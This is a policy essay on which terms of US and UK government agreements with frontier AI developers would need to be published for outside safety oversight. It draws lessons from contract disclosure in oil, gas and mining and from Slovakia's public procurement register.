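# What Disclosure of Government Agreements with AI Developers Would Make Safety Oversight Possible

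## Which agreements exist, and what outside scrutiny of them requires

Since 2024 the US and UK governments have signed agreements with the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Some agreements let government scientists test a model before the company releases it. Others are purchases, or statements that the two sides intend to work together. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has signed agreements with a US testing body, the US military and the British science ministry.

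Officials usually announce such an agreement on the day they sign it or soon after, but they seldom publish it. This is a little puzzling, because the announcements are meant to reassure the public that somebody competent is examining the models. They omit how long the testers get, what they may examine, and what happens if the company stops cooperating, and readers usually can't find these terms elsewhere. There are respectable reasons for secrecy, since the agreements touch on trade secrets and tests of hacking ability, but those reasons do not obviously apply to every clause.

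The question is which terms of an agreement would have to be public for outsiders to check whether it protects safety. Contract disclosure means publishing the signed text of an agreement, with its annexes and amendments, rather than an announcement or summary. Outside scrutiny means checking by people who are not party to the agreement, such as legislators, courts, auditors, journalists, researchers and rival firms.

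The agreements fall into four kinds.

| Kind | Parties | Binding in law? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | The US testing centre, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Probably not, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI | Announcements |
| Memorandum of understanding | The UK science ministry and OpenAI | No | The full text |
| Defence contract | The US Department of Defense, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and later others | Yes | Announcements, plus redacted pages that a lawsuit brought out |
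| Pre-release framework | The US government and any developer that takes part | No, though developers may feel pressed to join | The executive order behind it, but not the framework |

### Testing agreements

A testing agreement lets a government body evaluate a developer's models, often before release. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

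The first two agreements, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, date from August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, described them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for the U.S. AI Safety Institute to receive major new models before and after their public release.

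On 5 May 2026 the agency announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public account of what CAISI does. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack learns little if the model refuses to answer. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

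That is a fair amount of information, but nearly all of it describes what the parties do, and very little describes what they are required to do. Developers frequently hand over a model without safeguards, for example, but that doesn't show whether any of them has to. NIST gave no minimum testing period, did not list the models behind the 40 evaluations, and did not explain who decides what the centre may publish. The renegotiation is the most frustrating item, because an outsider would need both the old and new texts of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to find out what changed, and the change may be important for safety.

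Neither the government nor the companies appear to have released a signed version of any of the five agreements, and even their legal form must be partly inferred. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", which suggests that they still bind neither side. When those two agreements were new, TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with a California bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would penalize companies for violations, whereas departing from a voluntary memorandum would carry no penalty. NIST did not explain whether the three newer agreements take the same form. A mostly nonbinding memorandum can also contain a few binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality.

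The announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message on 11 May, six days after publication. The link later led to CAISI's general website. Copies survive, so outsiders lost little information, but the episode shows that an announcement is a weak substitute for a text that an agency must keep public.

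Some test results have also reached the public through the companies. NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after evaluations by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). These posts are useful evidence that testing can lead to repairs, but the companies chose what to report, and readers cannot tell which findings they left out. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

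### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent, on any subject, that usually isn't legally binding. The first US testing agreements were memoranda. The British memoranda cover much more than testing, and the government has published at least one of them online in full.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AISI, published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). It has four short sections. The first states a shared belief in the technology's promise, and the next two cover the use of AI in government and business, and the building of data centres and other infrastructure. Only the last, on technical information exchange, deals with safety. In it, the two sides undertake to work together to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks and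 to mitigate those risks. This work "may include" a new information-sharing programme, joint safety research, work on safeguards, and an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI.

The memorandum's closing lines describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Even the full text gives a researcher little to check, because it names no model, date or length of access. It does not cover whether AISI gets a version without safeguards, what AISI may publish, what OpenAI must report if something goes wrong, or how either side would end the arrangement. It mentions the existing partnership with AISI, which might contain such terms, but does not describe it. If OpenAI gave AISI nothing for a year, a critic could complain that it had ignored the spirit of the memorandum, but would struggle to find a term it had broken.

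Full publication is therefore not enough by itself, though it does let anyone see how little the two sides committed to and that the memorandum is not a safety agreement. Outsiders cannot determine either of these things about the US testing agreements.

### Defence contracts

An agreement's legal position changes when the government pays the developer. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These were prototype contracts, which bind both sides and under which a company develops and tries out a product for the military. They are usually made under "other transaction" authority, which lies outside the ordinary procurement rules. The public learned the companies' names, the ceiling and the general aim of building AI systems that carry out multi-step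 work across "a variety of mission areas", but not the contract terms.

A second round followed in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), the Pentagon would use software in classified settings from SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Google.

Most of what outsiders know about the contract language comes from litigation. Reporters at The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives a right to federal records subject to nine exemptions, and obtained more than 400 pages on the 2025 contracts and their later amendments. Many of the pages were heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They included one contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, and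 the reporters were still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. It took a lawsuit, with help from a specialist legal group, to get even a partial text of binding contracts between the government and four closely watched companies, and the article appeared more than a year after the contracts were awarded.

### The pre-release framework

The newest arrangement is an executive order, not a contract with a particular party. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text is public in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to do two things.

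One was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under the order's wording, a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, because the process measures only cyber capability.

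The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, which are organisations that get early access in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

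The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government a single day and still be within it. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block, point out in *New AI Executive Order* that an earlier version allowed 90 days. They also stress that, with no binding commitments, companies can choose when and how to engage.

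Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president would have needed a statute to create such a scheme, either an existing one or a new one from Congress, and the order invokes none. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court.

The framework is formally voluntary, but developers may not feel free to ignore it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, expected participation to be close to mandatory, because staying out could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation. Some evidence for this came on 26 June, before the framework was complete, when OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire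 to Licensing* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from the administration, and OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* went further and called the framework voluntary "in name only".

If these critics are right, disclosure also faces a difficulty, because publishing the framework would not reveal pressure that officials apply by telephone. Publication would at least show outsiders the limits of the written terms, so that they could recognise a demand that goes beyond them.

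Officials finalised the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They have since refused to produce it in a FOIA lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that the large companies had seen the rules, while the government had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AISI, which depends on developers'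 willingness to let it test their models.

### From a published text to changed conduct

Disclosure changes conduct only through an accountability chain: a government publishes the text, someone reads it, compares it with what the parties do and finds a gap, and then someone with power acts. Suppose a developer signs a testing agreement with CAISI, promising access to every new model for 30 days before release, and the government publishes the clause. Some months later, the developer releases a model that CAISI received only five days earlier.

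To scrutinise an agreement, an outsider needs the exact clause and anything that qualifies it. An announcement would be too vague to help. NIST announced in May that CAISI would conduct "pre-deployment evaluations", a term that covers both five days of testing before release and a single afternoon. The outsider also needs to know that the text is current. CAISI has already renegotiated its first two agreements, so a leaked copy from 2024 would prove little about what OpenAI owes today. The Intercept had a similar problem with Pentagon documents. Two of them indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refuse military requests. The department and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. They may well be right, but nobody outside can confirm it without the complete signed contract.

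Someone then has to read the clause closely enough to work out when the 30 days start and end. The clock might start when the developer sends login details, or when CAISI receives the finished model rather than an early version. "Release" might mean the public launch or the first outside customer, and under Executive Order 14409 those could be weeks apart. A general reader will pass over such definitions, but a rival firm, a specialist lawyer or an independent evaluator might examine them. A rival that gives CAISI its full 30 days has a commercial reason to look closely. Many contracts, though, will never attract a reader like that, and scrutiny can stop at this step because nobody is interested.

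Outsiders scrutinising a testing agreement are most likely to fail when they try to compare its terms with actual conduct. They need the model's release date, which is public, and the date testers got access, which only the developer and CAISI know. NIST attached no list of models or dates to its figure of 40 evaluations, and a centre that has stopped publishing research is unlikely to supply such dates in future. The developer might give the access date in the model's technical documentation, or an employee might leak it. Otherwise, outsiders can read the published clause but can't tell whether it has been breached. Requiring CAISI to publish the date its access began, once the model is released, would fix this with little effort.

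An outsider who learns that CAISI had only five days still can't tell whether the developer breached the agreement. The agreement may let CAISI waive the required period, and CAISI may have done so because its staff had spent the previous month on a nearly identical version. Or the update may have been too small to count as a new model. The outsider needs to know the exceptions as well as the rule, and to be told when the parties use them. Otherwise the developer can answer that the government agreed, and the outsider has no basis for disputing it.

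The last question is who can do anything about it. Under a binding contract, the government could withhold payment or sue. Under a memorandum, no court would help, and only political and commercial pressure would remain. A committee of Congress can hold hearings or issue a subpoena (Cooper and colleagues list both among the tools Congress keeps), a purchasing department can take its business elsewhere, and a newspaper can embarrass the company. CAISI has the best evidence, but its position is awkward. It may have consented to the five days, and it relies on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, since a company can presumably walk away from a voluntary agreement. PBS News also reported in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, so a White House that wanted the model released quickly might have some influence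 over whether CAISI's testers complain.

All five steps must succeed, so the chain is weaker than it looks. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If publication is certain but outsiders can learn the access date only one time in ten, the chain succeeds about one time in twenty (1 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05). A campaign can therefore win the release of a contract's text and still change nothing.

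However, the chain does not have to be completed every time, because a developer that expects somebody to compare the dates has a reason to allow the full 30 days. A published text also lets people challenge the terms themselves. A legislator who reads that testers get 30 days can object that this is too few without any information about anyone's conduct.

A term can matter a great deal for safety, but publishing it doesn't help outsiders check compliance if they can't observe whether the parties keep it. A duty to supply a model without safeguards probably helps a tester more than any number of extra days, yet outsiders never see the model that CAISI received. A duty on CAISI to publish a summary within 60 days of release matters less to the quality of the test, but anyone can check it by comparing the dates. Publishing the duty to supply the model without safeguards might still help an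 employee who knows what the company handed over but has never seen what it promised. Everyone else could check compliance only if a second term required the testers to state publicly which version they were given.

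## What publishing contracts did in oil, gas and mining

Dozens of countries publish the contracts they sign with oil, gas and mining companies. *Unfinished Business* (Pitman and Menard, 2023) recounts campaigners' two-decade push for this and is written from their side. The precedent matters for AI agreements because in both cases a government signs terms with a company that usually understands the subject better than the officials do. But compliance ought to be easier to check in mining, where anyone can see whether a company has built the road it promised and customs officers record what leaves the port. Hardly anyone sees what a developer gives CAISI. So if publishing contracts has achieved little in mining, publishing AI agreements will probably achieve less.

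### From state secret to norm

An oil or mining contract can run for decades. It sets the taxes and royalties that the company owes (a royalty is a share of output or sales), the state's stake in the project, and the company's duties to its workers, to nearby communities and to the land once extraction ends. Many contracts also contain a stabilisation clause, which can limit the government's ability to change the rules later. Some countries settle most of these terms in general law, but others negotiate them with each company, so citizens there can't learn from the statutes alone what the company running a particular mine owes.

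Many governments used to treat these contracts as state secrets and forbid their publication, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Delving into the world of oil, mining and gas contracts*. Some legal barriers remain. At the time of Pitman and Menard's survey, Trinidad and Tobago's petroleum and freedom of information acts both hindered disclosure, and Côte d'Ivoire cited confidentiality clauses in the contracts.

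*Contracts Confidential* (Rosenblum and Maples, 2009) examines governments' and companies' objections to disclosure. Rosenblum and Maples spoke to engineers, lawyers, bankers, officials and industry analysts to try to establish which information the parties could reasonably keep confidential. They judged that most payment figures were either already known within the industry or had little competitive value. Their main argument was that publication would help governments bargain. Companies know more than governments about what a fair deal looks like, and publication would narrow that gap by letting a finance ministry read what other countries had obtained. A summary from the Open Society Foundations, which funded the study's publisher, adds that no other industry's contracts are renegotiated so often, and that secrecy had therefore evidently not protected companies from having to reopen their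 deals.

The Open Government Partnership's *How Many Governments Are Disclosing Oil, Gas and Mining Licenses and Contracts?* credits Amnesty International with important early work in the campaign for contract disclosure. Amnesty had drawn attention to corruption risks around the Chad–Cameroon and Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipelines. In 2012 local groups pressed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) to take a position on contracts. EITI runs a voluntary standard for how countries publish data about oil, gas and mining. In each member country, a group of government, company and civil society representatives oversees the work, and EITI's international board scores the country's progress.

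EITI first encouraged members to publish contracts in 2013. In 2019 it made publication compulsory for contracts and licences that a country grants, signs or amends from 1 January 2021. Members must publish the full text rather than a summary, as EITI's *Contract transparency* explains, including any annex that sets out details relevant to the extraction rights. When an older contract is amended, the country must publish both the original and the amendment. Contracts from before 2021 that haven't been amended since are exempt, though EITI encourages members to publish them. This exemption is large because contracts signed many years ago govern most current production.

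International lenders also encouraged disclosure. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists contract disclosure among the "basic" practices on which it evaluates a country's public finances, and the World Bank Group's private-sector lender made contract transparency part of its requirements for extractive projects. By 2023 readers could find close to 3,000 documents from 99 countries in the online database ResourceContracts, whose staff had tagged the key clauses in more than 600 of them. Tagging matters for scrutiny because somebody who wants to compare royalty rates across Africa won't read 3,000 contracts to find them.

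### What countries publish and what they leave out

Pitman and Menard give the first three counts in this table, and EITI's *Unlocking progress* gives the last.

| Date | EITI countries with at least one contract published | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 of 51 | 57% |
| 2020 | 37 of 53 | 70% |
| 2023 | 40 of 57 | 70% |
| October 2024 | 41 of 55 | 75% |

Progress came before the compulsory rule took effect and then nearly stopped. The apparent rise after 2023 comes from one more country publishing and two fewer countries in the total. The counts are also not perfectly comparable, since EITI's later stocktake lists 35 for 2021, below the 37 it had reported a year earlier.

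Publishing a single contract is also a low standard. In 2023, only 10 of the 57 countries had published all or nearly all their contracts in every relevant sector, and 17 had published none. By October 2024, 16 countries were publishing all or most of their oil and gas contracts, and 16 were doing so for mining.

Disclosure most often fails with annexes and amendments. Most countries released the main document and little else. Only 11 included contracts amended since the start of 2021 in their EITI reporting. Some of the others may have had no amendments to release, but outsiders usually can't tell, because just 10 countries published any list of their active contracts. Guyana's list covered only contracts that were already public, so it couldn't show which ones were missing, and Armenia's left out amendments. Pitman and Menard considered three countries' lists good enough to confirm that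 the government had published everything it signed after the deadline.

In 2020, Senegal's EITI group listed every agreement, marked which ones were public, and used the list to work through those that weren't. By its 2021 report, it had published 250 of 251 contracts. The US testing agreements have no equivalent list. Outsiders know of five because NIST announced them, but they can't check whether there is a sixth, or a side letter to one of the five.

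A law requiring publication does not ensure it. The constitution of the Central African Republic requires the government to publish natural resource contracts within eight clear days of signature, and Nigeria's 2021 petroleum act allows a year. When Pitman and Menard checked, neither country had disclosed any contracts, nor had Kazakhstan or Tanzania, which also have disclosure laws. Peru has no such law but publishes its contracts well. Countries without a law do generally perform worse, so legislation probably makes some difference, but someone still has to make the responsible ministry comply. In EITI's 2024 stocktake, 15 countries named a lack of political will as a key obstacle.

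In 2025 the board assessed 12 countries, and EITI's *2025 Progress Report* records similar contract gaps in several of them. Ecuador needed to publish more of its oil and mining agreements, and Iraq needed to publish its service contracts with international oil companies. Angola had disclosed the scale of its oil-backed borrowing from Chinese investors but needed to disclose more about the terms. The Kyrgyz Republic did make progress, releasing 20 of its largest mining licences and licence agreements. EITI plans to put the next revision of its standard to the board in late 2028, so the rule should stay the same until then.

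Companies can publish contracts too, if the law allows it. In September 2021 the members of the International Council on Mining and Metals, many of them among the world's largest mining firms, promised to publish their new contracts with governments. Four years later, eight of 24 did so, up from three, according to Oxfam America's *From Pledges to Practice*. Most of the companies that published nothing had read the commitment as not applying to their contracts. The eight also released many older documents that the commitment didn't cover, so a contract's age evidently didn't stop a company that wanted to disclose it. Because the promise was voluntary and loosely defined, each company could decide what it covered. AI developers could do the same with their commitments to share models with governments if nobody defines what counts as a new model.

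### Contracts, payments and membership

Publishing contracts, publishing payments and joining EITI are three different measures, though people often discuss them as one. Contracts set out what a company owes, while payment reports show what it paid. Joining EITI commits a country to a whole programme of disclosure, to which contracts are a fairly recent addition.

Suppose a mine sells $200 million of copper in a year and pays the government a royalty of $6 million. The payment report alone doesn't show whether that amount is right, and the contract alone gives the 5% royalty rate but not what the company paid. With both documents and the sales figure, a journalist can work out that the company owed $10 million and ask about the missing $4 million. Like the payment figure, the date on which CAISI received a model is the record of conduct needed to check the clause.

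Records are most useful when they come from someone other than the party under scrutiny. Cameroon's official statistics showed gold exports of 22 kilograms in 2023, but the United Arab Emirates alone recorded more than 15 tonnes arriving from Cameroon that year. Cameroon's EITI report compared the two figures, a public argument followed, and the mines ministry tightened its rules on small-scale gold mining, all without the use of any contract text.

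The three measures also put the duty to disclose on different parties. *Stag Hunt Anti-Corruption Disclosures Concerning Natural Resources*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, contrasts EITI with section 1504 of the US Dodd-Frank Act. Under EITI, the final obligation lies with the host government, and an official who takes bribes has a strong incentive to neglect it. Section 1504 bypasses such officials by requiring companies to report their payments themselves.

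### What compulsory payment reports changed

The best statistical evidence concerns payments. Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada began to require their oil, gas and mining companies to publish each year what they paid every foreign government, by project and type of payment. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment*, used the fact that the requirement took effect in different years for different companies and never applied to companies based and listed elsewhere.

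His method, known as difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

effect = (change in payments by reporting companies) − (change in payments by other companies)

A rise in the copper price would push up payments by both groups, so the subtraction removes its effect. Rauter compared companies extracting the same type of resource in the same host country in the same year. He took his payment figures from the EITI reports of 13 host countries for 2010 to 2016, which cover years before and after the new duty began. The companies' own reports exist only for the years after. The estimated effect was an increase in payments of about 12%, or 0.114 on a logarithmic scale (e^0.114 − 1 ≈ 0.12). Payments by the two groups had moved in similar ways before the duty began, which makes it more plausible that the duty caused the difference.

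Reputation seems to explain much of the effect. Payments rose more among companies that campaigners had already targeted or that received heavy press coverage, and more in corrupt host countries. The campaign group Global Witness had meanwhile written a handbook on finding underpayment in the reports and trained journalists and activists to use it. So the companies had reason to expect scrutiny, and apparently changed their conduct before anyone exposed them. This is good evidence that disclosure can work because companies expect scrutiny, even if outsiders don't complete every step of the accountability chain each time.

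Rauter's result is evidence about payments, not contract texts. A low payment makes a bad headline more easily than a weak audit clause, which needs explaining. Contract publication is also hard to study in the same way, because researchers need to know which contracts became public and when, and most countries have no list of these. Pitman and Menard argue that negotiators who expect scrutiny draft more carefully. That seems likely, especially given Rauter's result, but they don't measure it.

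### Why it is hard to tell what membership does

Another weakness of the evidence on EITI membership is that countries choose to join. EITI's 2025 report cites a growing body of academic research linking better governance and transparency to more foreign investment and stronger tax collection. That link may be real even if EITI did not cause it. For example, a reforming government might join EITI and hire honest tax inspectors in the same year. If tax revenue then rose by a tenth, a comparison of members with non-members would attribute the whole increase to EITI, even if the inspectors had produced all of it.

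Comparing each country with its own past controls for differences between countries that don't change, such as geography or colonial history. It can't separate the effect of membership from that of the inspectors, who arrived at the same time.

The bias can also make membership look useless or harmful. Rauter notes that countries adopt the standard partly to get better access to aid and cheaper funding from the IMF and the World Bank, so a government in financial trouble may join just as its economy worsens. He also points out that the most corrupt governments may not join, and his payment data come only from countries that did. He expects this to make his estimate too low, since payment reports should matter most in the countries his data leave out.

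Departures also complicate the comparison. In March 2025 EITI removed Honduras, where the government had largely stopped taking part. A comparison of current members with all other countries now counts this failure among the non-members, which makes EITI look a little more successful. Rauter's study avoids the worst of these problems because European and Canadian legislators imposed the duty on companies whether or not they were already inclined to be honest.

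### Who receives the information

A field experiment in Mozambique avoided the selection problem by assigning information at random. After the discovery of a very large gas field off Cabo Delgado, a poor northern province, a coalition of public bodies and private organisations ran an information campaign there in spring 2017. It covered the gas, the revenue that might follow, and local people's legal rights to a share of the benefits. Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, studied 206 communities. In 50 of them, only the local leader received the information. In another 101, the campaign informed both the leader and the residents, and about half of these also held meetings to discuss how to spend future revenue. The remaining 55 received no information from the campaign.

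Informing only the leaders led them to keep more of the money meant for their communities. The researchers gave leaders money to buy food for community meetings and measured how much they didn't spend on food. Leaders kept 23% on average in communities without the campaign, and 14 percentage points more where only the leader had been informed. Residents there knew no more about the gas than residents of communities without the campaign, so the leaders hadn't passed on what they had learned.

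Where the campaign informed everyone, leaders did not keep more of the money. Residents' awareness of the discovery rose by 25 percentage points. They also became somewhat more active in community affairs and slightly more inclined to demand accountability (by 0.06 standard deviations). The likelihood of a violent event within five kilometres was 9 percentage points lower than the 13% in communities without the campaign, even though an insurgency was beginning in the province. Informing only leaders and informing the whole community led to significantly different results for how much money leaders kept, but not for violence, so the violence result should not carry too much weight in comparing the two approaches.

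None of the information came from a contract, and the campaign went well beyond publishing a document. Facilitators explained the material in local languages, actors performed it, and staff took a pamphlet from door to door. In 91% of the households surveyed, someone attended a meeting. The discussion meetings had no clear effect beyond that of the information itself. The experiment suggests that giving information only to people with power can help them exploit their position. Village chiefs are very different from software companies, but access to the White House framework for testing AI models is similarly uneven, because the large developers have seen the rules and the public has not.

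### Contracts that outsiders read and contested

The best-known renegotiation involved Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under a 2008 agreement, Chinese investors took 68% of the venture and agreed to pay for roads, hospitals and other public works from the mine's revenue. According to AidData's *Sicomines Copper-Cobalt Mine*, the plan was for $9 billion in loans, including $6 billion for infrastructure, when the government's annual budget was $2.7 billion. After criticism at home and abroad, the parties restructured the financing several times.

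EITI's *Sicomines* describes the rest of the case and gives EITI much of the credit. Congo's EITI group commissioned a study of the agreement and published it in December 2021. The study criticised the state's 32% share and found that the investors had undervalued the copper reserves. It also drew on a 2017 amendment, which the parties had disclosed only after the legal deadline. Under the original plan, profits would first repay the investments. The amendment sent some of the profits to shareholders instead, so anyone who read only the 2008 agreement would have misunderstood where the money was going.

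The study had no legal force. President Félix Tshisekedi sent the mines ministry and later the state's financial inspectorate to investigate, and in February 2023 the inspectorate issued its own audit, which found that the Chinese companies had earned nearly $10 billion in profits while Congo had received $822 million in infrastructure. *Uncertainties Remain With Renegotiated Chinese Mining Deal in DRC*, from Mining Focus Africa, reports that the inspectorate demanded that the investors raise their infrastructure spending to $20 billion. Tshisekedi took the matter to Beijing that May, and in January 2024 the government announced that the infrastructure budget would rise from $3 billion to $7 billion. Gécamines, the state mining company, would also receive a 1.2% royalty and the right to market 32% of the output, according to NorvanReports' *DRC strikes new $7 billion mine road-financing deal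 with China*.

Publication may have achieved only part of this. Tshisekedi had said that he wanted to renegotiate unbalanced contracts months before the study appeared. The 2008 deal was signed under his predecessor, Joseph Kabila, so he could attack it with little risk to himself, and he made renegotiating it a priority towards the end of his first term. Demand for cobalt had surged, and Congo produces about 70% of the world's supply, which presumably strengthened its bargaining position. Most importantly, the government was a party to the contract and could already read it.

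Before the 2021 study, the Carter Center, a US non-profit, found in 2017 that the consortium could not account for $685 million of about $1.16 billion allocated to infrastructure. The large increase in the budget came roughly six years later, under a president who wanted one. Outside analysis seems to have supplied arguments and figures, some of which the state's auditors later confirmed, and to have made the issue harder to drop. It probably would not have changed the contract without a willing president.

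The size of the gain is also open to dispute. EITI describes it as $4 billion in additional revenue, but the figure is an increase in the infrastructure budget, which the parties finance with loans to be repaid from the mine's earnings. In March 2025 a coalition of Congolese anti-corruption groups argued that the new terms still favoured the Chinese companies and had cost the country $132 million in 2024 alone, allAfrica reported. By March 2026 the government had appointed advisers for another audit, including the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

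Guyana's contract was also published, but no comparable renegotiation followed. After ExxonMobil found one of the largest recent deposits of crude oil off Guyana's coast, people repeatedly called on the government to release the production contract, and it became public in 2017. Analysts read it closely, and many Guyanese thought the terms were poor. EITI wrote in 2024 that this had led to open discussion and calls for better terms in future, but it reported no change to the contract. Guyana seems to have lacked a government determined to reopen the deal, even though the text was as available as in Congo.

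Published contracts can also be useful without leading to a renegotiation. In Armenia, local authorities reported that published contracts let them keep track of what companies owed to their communities. Analysts can test terms before anything has gone wrong. Trinidad and Tobago's EITI group examined six contracts under which the government takes a share of the oil and gas left after costs and pays the companies' taxes and royalties out of that share. The group found that the share fully covers those taxes only when prices and production are high. At lower prices, the government may have to make up the difference. No one had breached the contracts, and the analysts could find this weakness by doing arithmetic on the terms, without observing anyone's conduct.

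Guinea can now encourage work of this kind. In December 2025 its government published revised agreements for part of Simandou, one of the world's largest iron ore projects, including the terms on tax, the environment and access to infrastructure. A model that Guinea's EITI process had produced the same year put government revenue at $850 million to $1.7 billion a year at full production before 2035, depending on output and the iron ore price. Outsiders with the contract terms can check such a forecast and estimate revenue at lower prices than the modellers assumed.

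### Whether disclosure drives investors away

The industry has largely stopped saying that publishing contracts will drive investment elsewhere, though governments that resist publication often fear this. In 2018, when EITI countries had disclosed more than 800 contracts, the head of the International Council on Mining and Metals said that publication had "not caused the sky to fall in", Kaieteur News (2018) reported. By June 2023, 43 of the 59 corporate supporters that EITI assessed backed contract disclosure publicly. However, these companies had chosen to support EITI, and a public statement takes less commitment than releasing a contract.

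However, Rauter found that companies that had to report their payments cut new investment in host countries by 28% relative to companies that did not. In Africa, they also bid for and won fewer oil and gas licences. Investors appear to have expected the rules to burden these companies, since their shares lost about 2.8% of their value around the events that made the rules more likely.

As reporting companies cut their investment in the host countries, companies outside the rules increased theirs. But when a licence went to a non-reporting company, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that went to reporting companies. Rauter attributes this more to the uneven reach of the rules than to disclosure itself. Some companies drew the same conclusion. The French oil company Total, which had to report, wrote to the US securities regulator in 2020 asking it to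 impose the same duty on American competitors.

When a host country publishes contracts, the rule can cover every company that operates there, so disclosure is less uneven in that respect. A company could still prefer a country that keeps its contracts secret. Rauter found no sign that reporting companies moved investment between countries, probably because finding new projects is expensive. But those companies also had little to gain by moving, because the payment rules applied to them wherever they went. His study therefore can't show what happens when only one country publishes its contracts.

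If the US government published one AI developer's testing terms but not its rivals', that developer would be at a competitive disadvantage and might reasonably complain. Treating developers equally would resolve that complaint, but they could still refuse to sign, which is a more serious risk in AI than in mining. A mining company that wants copper has to accept some government's terms, because the deposits can't be moved. An AI developer that dislikes publication can decline to sign a voluntary testing agreement and release its model anyway.

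## What publishing contracts did in public procurement

*Shedding light on public contracts*, a study by the Czech anti-corruption campaign Rekonstrukce státu, reports that campaigners for open contracting first focused on large concessions in land, infrastructure and the extractive industries, and later extended the idea to other contracts. Ordinary purchases are easier to study because a country may sign only a few dozen mining contracts but buys roads, scanners and office chairs every week, so researchers can compare thousands of similar contracts from before and after a rule changed.

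### How the Slovak rule works

In Slovakia, most public contracts signed since 1 January 2011 take effect only once they are published online. Corruption scandals had been a major issue in the 2010 election, and the new justice minister, Lucia Žitňanská, had promoted the idea since 2009 (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, *Measuring the benefits of open contracting*, 2020).

*Zákon č. 546/2010 Z. z* (Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, 2010), a Slovak act passed that December, requires ministries to send signed contracts without delay to the Government Office, which runs a public online register. Municipalities and some other bodies use their own websites. A contract takes effect the day after it goes online, unless the parties have agreed on a later date. If it has not appeared within a week of signing, the supplier can submit it to the official Commercial Journal. If nobody has published it within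 three months of signing, the law treats it as never concluded.

The rule covers written contracts that concern public money, public property or European Union funds, whatever their value. The original act exempted seven kinds of contract, including employment contracts, securities deals, and contracts of the two intelligence services. Contracts for dealing with an emergency that threatens life, health, property or the environment take effect without publication.

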